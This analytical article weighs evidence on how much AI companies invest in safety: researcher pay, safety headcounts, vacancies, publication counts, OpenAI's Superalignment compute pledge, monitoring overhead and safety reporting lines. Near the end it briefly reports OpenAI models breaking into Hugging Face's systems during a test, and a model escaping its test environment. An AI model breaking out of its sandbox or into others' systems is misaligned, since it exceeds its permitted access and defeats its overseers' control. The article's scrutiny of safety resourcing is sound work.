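Shares also take time to turn into money. Fore reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company announced its 2026 earnings. Until they sell, safety staff have a financial interest in the share price of the company whose products they are supposed to check.

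### What Anthropic's filing contains about safety staff

None of these totals separates safety staff from other staff. EconoTimes points out that the final prospectus gives the number of options and stock units but not how the company distributed them among workers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, also describes a special class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. Those shares carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so they add nothing to anyone's pay.

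Anthropic wrote in the filing, "We take internal parity into account when determining executive compensation" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). The company adds that all its co-founders receive equal compensation. The statement about parity concerns executives and does not commit the company to paying safety and capabilities staff equally.

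The founders' awards still allow a small comparison of the two kinds of work. Jack Clark runs the institute that includes the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for catastrophic abilities, while other founders have titles such as chief compute officer and chief science officer. The pay tables cover only Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. But Gerut found that each of the seven founders holds 2,185,400 options they can already use and 639,500 stock units due after the listing, which implies that Clark received the same awards as the founders in charge of computing power and science.

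The seven founders received equal amounts, but this arrangement did not include the thousands of people they later hired, so it is a poor basis for generalising about pay. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut that giving every founder the same amount is unusual and that pay generally becomes more closely tied to a person's position over time.

The executives' pay is more useful as a warning that salary can be a small part of total pay. Dario and Daniela Amodei each had a salary of $654,167 in 2025. His total pay for the year was $18 million and hers was $16.4 million, according to a Reuters report on the then unpublished prospectus, summarised in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). Salary was therefore about 4% of each total. Krishna Rao, who joined in 2024, had a higher salary of $720,250, so a ranking by salary alone would have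 put the chief executive below him.

Even these totals are uncertain. They differ by $1.6 million, although Anthropic says the founders receive equal compensation, and Gerut gives a lower value of about $13 million for the stock and options. The accounts may include different items. Two reports on the same company's filing differ by millions of dollars on the pay of its best-known employee, so outsiders should be cautious about estimates for safety researchers whose pay appears in no filing.

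### Who receives the largest offers

A few researchers earn far above ordinary salary ranges. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid people at leading AI companies earn more than $30 million a year, while most of their colleagues earn around $1 million. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) attributes the gap to the "superstar effect", a term from the economist Sherwin Rosen. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and hiring more people does not make up for lower quality.

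Both conditions apply to AI research. ChatGPT has almost a billion users and runs on a handful of models, so one good idea can reach all those users. Compute limits how many ideas a company can test. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher learns something from two of them, and a superstar learns something from three. A second very good researcher would learn from the same two, so the company has to hire the superstar to get the third result.

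Epoch AI does not divide these researchers into safety and capabilities staff, and its argument could apply to either group. A training method that stops a model from deceiving people also reaches every user, and safety researchers also need good judgement about which experiments to run. But employers pay for benefits they can keep, such as the revenue from a more capable model, and much of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

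Two of Epoch AI's other explanations for very high pay also apply more to capabilities researchers. Companies in a race will pay a great deal for anything that slightly improves their chance of winning, and top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run. Safety researchers have some of this knowledge, particularly if they work on training, but people who build the models probably have more. The largest offers therefore probably go mainly to capabilities researchers, and sometimes to safety researchers whose methods also improve the product.

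Public information about the offers is consistent with this prediction but doesn't prove it. *What OpenAI Researcher Salaries Tell Us About The AI Talent Battle* (Konrad, 2025) reports Altman's 2025 claim that Meta was offering OpenAI staff packages of $100 million or more. Meta was recruiting for a project to build what it calls personal superintelligence, which is capabilities work. The advertised value of such a package can be much higher than what the person collects. Kabir mentions a researcher who reportedly joined Meta for more than $1 billion and left after a year.

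A single offer of this size can distort a comparison between teams. If everyone on a 50-person safety team and a 50-person capabilities team earns $1.5 million, except for one capabilities researcher who earns $30 million, the capabilities team's average is $2.07 million, 38% higher than the safety team's. The median is $1.5 million on both teams, and only the median shows whether an ordinary safety researcher loses money by choosing safety.

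### Leaked pay bands and salary websites

Leaks can reveal some of what advertisements omit. In July 2025 Konrad obtained OpenAI's internal pay tiers and its methods for improving offers. OpenAI declined to comment. If internal tiers include equity, they are better evidence than an advertised range because they show what the company normally gives someone at each level. They don't show whether managers place safety recruits at a lower level than equally skilled model-builders. They also go out of date quickly, and these appeared just as Meta's offers were raising pay at the top of the market.

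Sites such as Levels.fyi collect pay reports from employees, usually with the employee's level and a breakdown into salary, bonus and stock. Epoch AI used Levels.fyi to estimate what OpenAI pays researchers at its L4 and L5 levels. These reports are more informative about total compensation than any job advertisement, and a large number of them can show roughly what a typical person at a given level earns.

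The sites are much less reliable for comparing two teams. If one in ten members of a 50-person safety team reports their pay, there are only five entries, spread over several levels and hiring years. People who have just received a very good or very bad offer may be more likely to contribute. Job titles also make it hard to tell teams apart, since "research scientist" covers both someone who looks for deception in a model and someone who makes it better at writing code.

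Reports of equity are particularly error-prone because one person may enter the shares' value on the day of the award and another their current value. The early recruit in the first section's example, with a $350,000 salary and shares that quadrupled in price, could honestly report either $550,000 or $1.15 million. With only five entries from the safety team, that choice alone could create or hide a pay gap in the data.

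There is good evidence of parity at OpenAI between the base salaries of safety and capabilities researchers in ordinary posts. Among the highest-paid researchers, there are signs that capabilities work pays more, though seniority could explain the difference in the advertisements. It is still unclear, at OpenAI and elsewhere, how the two groups compare on equity. A company could largely answer this without revealing anyone's pay by publishing the median stock awards for new safety researchers and new capabilities researchers at each level every year.

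## Counts of safety staff, vacancies and publications

Equal pay for safety researchers is weak evidence that a company prioritizes safety if it employs hardly any of them. But companies seldom publish their safety headcount, so outsiders have counted the safety staff they could find, or counted vacancies and publications instead.

### Two counts of people

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, suggested that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

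Olson called the figure "a rough estimate". According to Mentat, the column does not explain her counting method or define a safety role. Including or excluding enforcement analysts or policy staff, for example, could change the total a good deal.

The breakdown by company is incomplete. Mentat attributes two or three people to xAI and about 200 to OpenAI, but it is unclear whether those numbers come from Olson. If they do, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them, and the 3.4% average includes both a company with a large safety department and one with almost no safety staff.

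A worldwide count from September 2025 has far lower numbers for the same companies. Its compiler estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety, and another 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy. The technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and leaves out xAI. The total for the three companies is 85, less than a quarter of Olson's total.

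One reader was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few safety staff. The compiler of the estimates replied that they came from the companies' research agendas and publications, and covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The compiler accepted that the numbers might be too low, because both companies had grown quickly and many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

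Other entries in the worldwide count were probably too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant subjects. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

The two counts rank the companies differently. In the 2025 count, Anthropic has nearly three times as many technical safety staff as OpenAI. If the figures in Mentat's summary all come from Olson, OpenAI has more safety staff than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Hiring in the six months between the counts may explain some of the difference, but a rise from 15 to 200 at OpenAI much more likely reflects different definitions of safety work.

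### Choosing the denominator

Olson's 3.4% is safety staff as a share of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If a third of the 11,000 employees, or about 3,670, are research staff, the same 373 people would be about 10% of research staff.

The 10% figure is fair only if all 373 are research staff. If 100 of them were enforcement analysts or policy staff, the correct figure would be 273 out of 3,670, or 7.4%.

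Such a mismatch can produce implausible results. Dividing the 200 safety staff attributed to OpenAI by the roughly 500 people in its research organisation would imply that two in five of its researchers work on safety. More likely, many of the 200 work outside the research organisation, or the two figures use different definitions.

Combining counts from different dates can also produce misleading percentages. Dividing Anthropic's 40 safety staff in the 2025 count by its roughly 5,300 employees in November 2026 gives 0.8%, but the safety count is more than a year older than the employee count, and Anthropic hired heavily in between.

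Safety staff's share of all employees also falls whenever a company expands its other departments. Mentat mentions a report, published three days after Olson's column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If a hypothetical company with 200 safety staff among its 5,000 employees doubled in size without hiring more safety staff, their share would drop from 4% to 2%, although the same people would be doing the same work.

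Whether that drop matters depends on the kind of safety work. A company with more customers has more accounts to investigate and more misuse to stop, so its enforcement staff should probably grow with the business. Alignment researchers study the model itself, so a company doesn't need more of them just because it hires more sales staff. Comparing their number with the number of researchers who build the models is more informative than calculating their share of the whole workforce.

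### What companies disclose

Companies could settle most of this by publishing the numbers. In its survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report in which outside experts grade AI companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team working mainly on technical safety research. It asked them to count each person once, under their main team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

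Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number for its safety staff. It reported "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on product safety, such as classifiers and jailbreak prevention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how many people were in them. Google DeepMind answered other parts of the survey but has no published answer to this question.

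| Company | Technical safety staff in the 2025 worldwide count | Safety staff according to Mentat | Answer to the Future of Life Institute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | No figure | Teams named, no number |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | No figure | No answer to this question |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 | Teams named, no number |
| Meta | 5 | Not covered | Teams named, no number |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 | Survey not returned |
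| Z.ai | Not listed | Not covered | 10+ |

OpenAI's answer helps to check the other counts. The company listed eight subteams and projects, including Preparedness, mechanistic interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations. If only 15 people did this work, the eight would average fewer than two people each. The answer is more recent than the 2025 count, and one person can work on several projects, but 15 still looks too low.

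A missing number is weak evidence that a team is small. The Future of Life Institute let companies skip questions in the survey for the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and told them it planned to publish every response in full, so some may have left out staffing figures to hide them from rivals. Still, a company with an impressively large safety team would have had good reason to mention its size. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs about mental health, public policy and security in the 2026 survey's optional comment box, but gave no staff figures there either.

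xAI returned the survey for the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) but not the one for 2026. In the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommended that the company build a substantial one. This is consistent with the two or three people in Mentat's summary. Neither source is a staff list, though, and a company that does not answer questions leaves less evidence of whatever team it has.

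Stock-market filings are a possible alternative to voluntary surveys. US rules generally require companies that sell shares to the public to describe their workforce, including the number of employees, but do not require them to report safety staff separately. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement identifies who elects the directors and mentions the company's commitment to AI safety and a trust whose members are meant to include AI safety experts, but it gives no figure for safety staff.

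Even a precise total headcount might not help in judging the relative size of xAI's safety team. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose workforce includes the people who build rockets and satellites. A safety team of either three or thirty people would be close to 0% of that workforce.

### Vacancies

Job vacancies show where a company wants to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the open roles at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, in early March 2026. It found that sales and related jobs had become the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

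| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related jobs, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related jobs, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson did not report safety as a separate category. Some safety vacancies presumably fall under research, and others, such as jobs for enforcement analysts or policy staff, under other categories. The research percentages therefore can't be used as an estimate of safety hiring or as an upper limit on it.

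OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, 3% of its listed roles. That implies roughly 700 openings in total, including about 50 in research of every kind. Even if half of those research openings were for safety, OpenAI would have been advertising about 25 safety research jobs, only slightly more than its chip jobs.

A company's research staff can grow even when research makes up a small or falling share of its vacancies. Suppose a company has 100 openings one year, 20 of them in research, and 300 the next year, 36 of them in research. Research has fallen from 20% of the openings to 12%, but the company is trying to hire nearly twice as many researchers. The share fell because openings in other departments increased faster.

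Denain and Hutcheson warn that vacancies show the staff a company wants rather than the staff it has. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet, and a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. A burst of safety vacancies could also be a sign of either investment or resignations, because a safety team that loses half its members will advertise for replacements.

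Differences between companies also distort the shares. Google's sales force sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind has little need to advertise for salespeople. If it had as many safety vacancies as Anthropic, safety could appear to make up a larger share of its hiring. Olson's count has the same problem if the 11,000 employees include Anthropic's salespeople but not the Google staff who do the same job for DeepMind.

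Vacancies could still help track one company over time. Someone who saved every job advertisement each month and sorted them by main duties could see whether safety openings were keeping pace with openings for model-builders. Resignation dates would help separate new jobs from replacements.

### Publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counts companies' publications rather than their staff. The sample had 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023.

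Finke collected the title and date of each item and had Google's language model Gemini estimate the probability that the title was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, and as non-safety otherwise. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety items changed over time.

The share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, which Finke called a "very robust downwards trend" and the biggest surprise in the data. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

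The samples are small for drawing conclusions about trends. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post in a year with six would change that year's share by 17 percentage points. Fitting a smooth curve spreads the effect over several years but adds no information. Finke also noted in a later version of the analysis that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

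Rounding also causes errors. If Gemini assigned a title a 40% probability of being about safety, 35% capabilities and 25% something else, the item would count as non-safety even though safety was the most likely subject. Titles also give little basis for classifying research that serves both safety and capabilities.

Even if every publication were correctly classified as safety or capabilities, the counts would not show how many people work on safety, because companies choose what to publish. For example, a company might have 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, with every ten researchers producing five results a year. If it publishes all 10 safety results but only 5 of the 40 capabilities results, to keep the rest from competitors, safety makes up 67% of its publications but 20% of its research staff.

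If the company then adds 50 scientists who use AI to study proteins or the weather, and they publish all 25 of their results, safety's share of the company's publications falls to 25%, even though the teams that build and test its main model have not changed.

Readers of Finke's analysis thought that both effects were present in the real data. One commenter argued that AI companies rarely publish research that improves their best language models, but that many still publish useful safety work. The commenter also pointed out that Google DeepMind does much more scientific research than the other two companies, which makes its share of safety publications look lower. Finke had expected successful capabilities research to be published after a delay of about six months, but the commenter replied that most of it is never published.

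Another reader noticed that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the count seems to have missed. This could explain part of Anthropic's apparent decline if its researchers moved more of their work to that site over the years. Finke agreed that a new version should include the missing posts. Until somebody repeats the count with them, the decline is poor evidence that Anthropic has moved staff away from safety.

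Publications can also understate safety work because some of it is confidential or dangerous to publish. A team that discovers how to get past a model's safeguards against biological weapons may have good reason not to explain the method, and investigators who ban fraudsters may never write a paper. Finke mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who reported more difficulty getting permission to publish. If that is common there, a low publication count could reflect tight control over a large safety staff.

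Each item also counts once, whether it took one person a week or thirty people a year. Finke considered this the analysis's biggest fault and suggested using research papers instead of blog posts. Weighting each paper by its number of authors would bring the measure closer to staff time, though it would still miss any work that companies don't publish.

### Safety work outside safety teams

Companies can object that all these methods miss safety work done by people in other teams. A product engineer may spend a week fixing a model's answers about self-harm, or a researcher may remove dangerous material from the training data. Someone searching team names for "safety" might also have found fewer people after OpenAI's reorganisation, even if nobody had changed jobs.

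The objection is right that the counts leave out safety work by other employees, and small amounts of time can add up. If the other 10,600 or so employees at Olson's four companies each spent 2% of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of about 210 full-time staff, raising the total from 373 to about 585, or 5.3% of the workforce.

To reach 10%, all the other employees would have to spend nearly 7% of their time on safety, or about one working day every three weeks. That is plausible for engineers who train or deploy models, but not for most salespeople, recruiters and accountants, so the engineers would have to spend far more time on it to make up the difference.

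If a company counts the hours that product engineers spend on safety, it should also subtract the hours that safety researchers spend making the product more useful. Those hours might be a good part of the researchers' time.

One full-time safety researcher also differs in practice from twenty engineers who each give 5% of their time. The engineers know the product well and can fix a problem where it arises. But their managers judge them mainly on other work, so their safety hours are the easiest to give up when a deadline approaches. A full-time researcher can also spend six months on a hard problem, which an engineer with two hours a week for safety cannot do.

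A company that believes outsiders are undercounting its safety work could ask a random sample of staff in every department to record their time for two weeks. It could then publish the time spent on safety as full-time equivalents, next to the number of people whose main job is safety and the totals for research staff and all employees.

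## How much computing power safety research has received

How much research a safety team can do depends on its computing power as well as its size. Most of the public evidence on how much computing power safety teams get concerns a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. The company and its former staff disagree about whether it kept the promise.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build a model that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute and hand it most of the remaining work. The team therefore needed compute even more than staff. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023),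 Leike said that AI researchers would be easier to recruit than people because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the processors that run AI models.

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways in its announcement. In the opening lines, it said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which sounds like a promise to the team. Further down, it said the 20% was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years, with the new team as its main research bet but many other teams expected to contribute. Leike used both versions in one sentence to Filan, saying that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

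Under either wording, the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post reported that limit, but Wiblin told listeners that the project would get over 20% of OpenAI's computational resources, which would be a much larger promise at a fast-growing company. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The pledge improved OpenAI's reputation before the company had provided any of the compute. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, doubted that the team's plan would work but praised the pledge as "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

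### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

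The team still produced some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In April 2026, The New Yorker published a more precise estimate from four people who worked on the team or closely with it. They put its actual resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Zvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, and Tech Brew summarised the findings in the same way.

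The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. The magazine reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

It is unclear whether the 1% to 2% refers to the number of chips or to their computing power. For example, if a company had 100 old chips and 100 new ones that were each three times as fast, a team with four of the old chips would have 2% of the chips but only 1% of the computing power.

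The two reports may also share sources. Kahn's were anonymous, and some of them may be among the New Yorker's four, so the reports may have fewer than ten sources in total. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint under his own name. He told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed", but he gave no figures.

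### When the shortage began

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI rehired Altman after its staff rebelled, and Sutskever never returned to work. The sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to get it compute. Their account fits Leike's public complaint when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had "sometimes" been struggling for compute "over the past few months". But one source said the shortage had affected the team from the beginning.

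If the five are right, the team's compute depended partly on one person's standing, much as a department's budget at the University of Illinois depended partly on its power. If the one is right, the chief scientist could not get his own team the promised compute even while he sat on the board. Both accounts could be true if the team was always well below 20% and fell further behind after November.

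Other OpenAI teams were also short of compute, so the Superalignment team's 1% to 2% should be compared with its share of research staff. The team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. OpenAI's research organisation had 500 people in late 2025. At that size, the team would have been 5% of the staff, and 1% to 2% of the compute would have given its members less than half the average per person. The organisation was probably smaller in 2024, which would make the gap larger.

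But much of a company's compute serves customers, so researchers can't use it. If serving customers took half of OpenAI's total, the team had 2% to 4% of the rest, much closer to its share of the staff. The evidence that OpenAI gave the team less than it had promised is therefore stronger than the evidence that it treated the team worse than other teams.

### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research (US Senate, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the commitment, so it did not have to give a number.

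The company also said in its reply that it had always intended the promise to cover safety work across the company. Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August, quoted by NDTV, saying that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company".

The 2023 announcement supports part of this answer, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it limited the promise to aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. Altman's version would let OpenAI count that existing work toward the promise too. Read literally, his post also enlarged the promise by omitting that it covered only compute secured by July 2023.

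Murati's reported remark is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's answer. If the commitment was unrealistic when Leike asked about it, OpenAI could hardly have been keeping it all along, unless she meant the team's share of computing power and the company was counting everyone's.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth. When a company is growing, these readings soon result in very different amounts of compute.

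Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and that its total tripled every year. Under the table's fixed reading of the promise, OpenAI would set aside 20 units for the whole four years. Under the spread and delayed readings, it would provide the equivalent of 20 units for one year, distributed over the four years.

| Reading of the promise | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
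|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing: 20% of whatever OpenAI has | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fixed: 20 units throughout | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Spread: 5 units each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Delayed: 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The percentages are shares of OpenAI's total compute at each date. If the pledge is read as a fixed amount of compute, OpenAI could meet it in full while safety's share fell from 20% to less than 1%.

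If the promise was to the Superalignment team itself, the sources' accounts rule out the growing and fixed readings. Both readings required the team to have at least 6.7% of OpenAI's compute throughout its first year, which is more than three times the New Yorker's upper figure.

The spread reading comes closer to what the sources describe. With compute tripling each year, OpenAI's total would have averaged about 1.6 times the 2023 stock over the team's ten months. A share of 1% to 2% would have come to between 1.6 and 3.3 units a year, compared with the 5 that OpenAI owed. OpenAI still broke its promise, but by a smaller margin than a comparison of 2% with 20% suggests.

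The reported figures best fit the reading that the team would get most of its computing power late, since a team on that schedule would have had 1% or 2% at first. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, before it could have received the large final allocation.

If OpenAI instead promised the compute to work on superintelligence alignment anywhere in the company, these sources cannot show that it broke the promise. They knew what their own team received, but they may not have known how much compute other teams used for related work. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still provide what it promised. With compute tripling each year, all 20 units would take about 0.7% of its compute in the final year.

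The promise was therefore a poor signal of commitment, even if OpenAI meant it sincerely, because an uncommitted company could easily have made it too. OpenAI gained recruits and goodwill in 2023, while the cost came later and shrank relative to everything else it owned. The New Yorker reported that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, but Leike described the pledge to the magazine as "a pretty effective retention tool".

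### What counts as safety compute

The percentage of computing power that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety work. Safety researchers use computing power for experiments, and companies use it to test models before release and to monitor them while they run. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests could count too.

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 20 for safety experiments, 10 for testing before release, 60 for monitoring and 110 for that kind of training.

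| What the company counts | Units | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety experiments only | 20 | 2% |
| Experiments and testing | 30 | 3% |
| Experiments, testing and monitoring | 90 | 9% |
| All of these and training in instructions and refusals | 200 | 20% |

A critic could honestly report that this company spends 2% of its compute on safety, and the company could honestly report 20%.

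The computing power used for safety experiments is the best measure of how much priority a company gives to safety research. Managers can usually cancel these experiments without delaying a product, so they have to choose deliberately to keep them going when processors are short. Testing is harder to cut if the release procedure requires it, and monitoring needs more computing power as people use the models more. Monitoring might prevent more harm this year than the experiments do, but a company could expand it while giving its researchers far too little computing power.

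In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as one example. He writes that OpenAI invests heavily in alignment, but doesn't say what share of its compute goes to it. If he is right about the overlap, outsiders will find that claim harder to check, because work that serves both purposes is hard to divide. But a company could report the mixed work as a separate category, and most safety experiments would still be easy to identify.

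The Superalignment plan involved the same kind of overlap. Leike told Filan that an automated researcher would run ordinary machine-learning experiments, like those used to make models more capable, and help decide which alignment questions to study. Computing power used to teach a model to run such experiments would therefore speed up capabilities research too.

Leike thought that alignment would still gain more from automation, because far fewer people worked on it. Whether it does depends on how companies divide the automated researchers. If a company has 95 people on capabilities and 5 on alignment, and adds 1,000 automated researchers in the same proportions, alignment's share of the work is still 5%. That share rises only if executives assign alignment a larger share of the new researchers by giving it more compute. As models do more of the research, a safety team's compute will probably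 become a better measure of its capacity than its headcount.

### The running cost of monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the overhead of a new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, which is the computing power used to run models and produce output. The overhead varies considerably by type of work. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it.

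This 20% is measured against the computing power used by the monitored work, and is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. The system covers only part of what OpenAI does. When the company published the figure, it required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools, and for all tool use by Astra, a model it had not yet released. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warned of "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring, which is too high. Even if a company monitored all the work on a cluster at this rate, every 100 units of ordinary work would need 20 more for monitoring, so monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units, or 16.7%.

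The overhead's true share of OpenAI's compute is probably much smaller. OpenAI has not said how much of its compute the monitored work uses, but if that work used 30 of every 100 units, the overhead would be 6 units, or 5.7% of the new total of 106.

Even so, whether OpenAI has kept its 2023 promise could depend on how much of this monitoring counts towards it. If compute triples every year, as in the earlier example, the whole promise would take about 0.7% of OpenAI's compute in the final year, so an overhead of 5.7% would cover it several times over. OpenAI could count all of that monitoring under Altman's version of the promise, which includes safety efforts across the company. Under the original announcement, it could count only monitoring that helps to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and much of the system's work is meant to stop present models from breaking into other computers.

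Some of the compute that OpenAI gave up for safety that summer would not appear in any team's allocation. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Other projects may have used the processors, in which case OpenAI mainly lost time. If the processors sat idle, it lost computing power that no safety researcher received. OpenAI also wrote that safety and alignment work would move into its more secure computing environments first, while many other jobs on Astra waited. That priority is a real advantage for researchers, but a percentage of annual compute would not reflect it.

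OpenAI delayed a large training run after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. A company that was not committed to safety would normally be reluctant to make that sacrifice, but fear of a second breach would have given even such a company a reason to slow down.

All these figures come from OpenAI or its former staff, so they are no guide to how Anthropic or Google DeepMind divides its compute.

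### A third of research budgets

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science* that a third of AI research budgets should go to safety. That amount would grow with a company's budget, unlike the fixed amount OpenAI promised. It would cover salaries and other costs as well as compute, so a company could meet the target without giving safety researchers a third of its processors.

Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. If the one-third target were applied to that compute, it would come to about $1.7 billion, while 2% would be about $100 million.

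A small safety team might struggle to use so much compute well. If 50 researchers shared $1.7 billion of compute a year, each would have about $33 million, and the team might run huge experiments just to use up its budget. A company could raise safety's share over several years while it hired more people. Automated researchers would ease the problem because they could use a lot of compute without a matching increase in staff. People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers.

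Companies could also meet the target by changing labels. The hypothetical company with 1,000 units of compute raised its safety share from 2% to 20% just by reclassifying training, and a binding target of a third would give it a reason to reclassify more. Regulators would need a common definition of safety research and access to compute logs. The easiest rule to enforce would count only work with no direct use in a product, but it would discourage alignment research that improves the models people use.

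Competition is another difficulty. A company that moved a third of its research budget to safety while its rivals moved none would probably fall behind them and might lose customers and staff. A rule that applied to every company would reduce that disadvantage, though companies in countries without one would still gain.

A third is also not obviously the right share. A company that trains the most capable models may need to devote more than that to safety, while one that adapts small models for translation may need far less. But a uniform share is easier to negotiate and check than a separate target for each company.

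## Rank, promotion and say over decisions

Reporting lines, promotions and written rights to stop a release are a better measure of a safety team's influence than its budget, because a company could spend a third of its research budget on safety and still put the team under an executive whose main job is to release models. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, where the press has covered several reorganisations of the safety teams.

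### Who leads safety work

Saachi Jain became OpenAI's interim head of safety in July 2026 and still held the post in August. Jain works under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Gizmodo. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. If Chen reports to Sam Altman, the chief executive, the head of safety is three levels below Altman.

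The chain of command seems to have been shorter until the spring of 2026. Altman then handed oversight of safety to Chen and of security to Greg Brockman, the company's president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information. A model's escape from its test environment is a failure of both safety and security, so two chains of command now have to deal with it.

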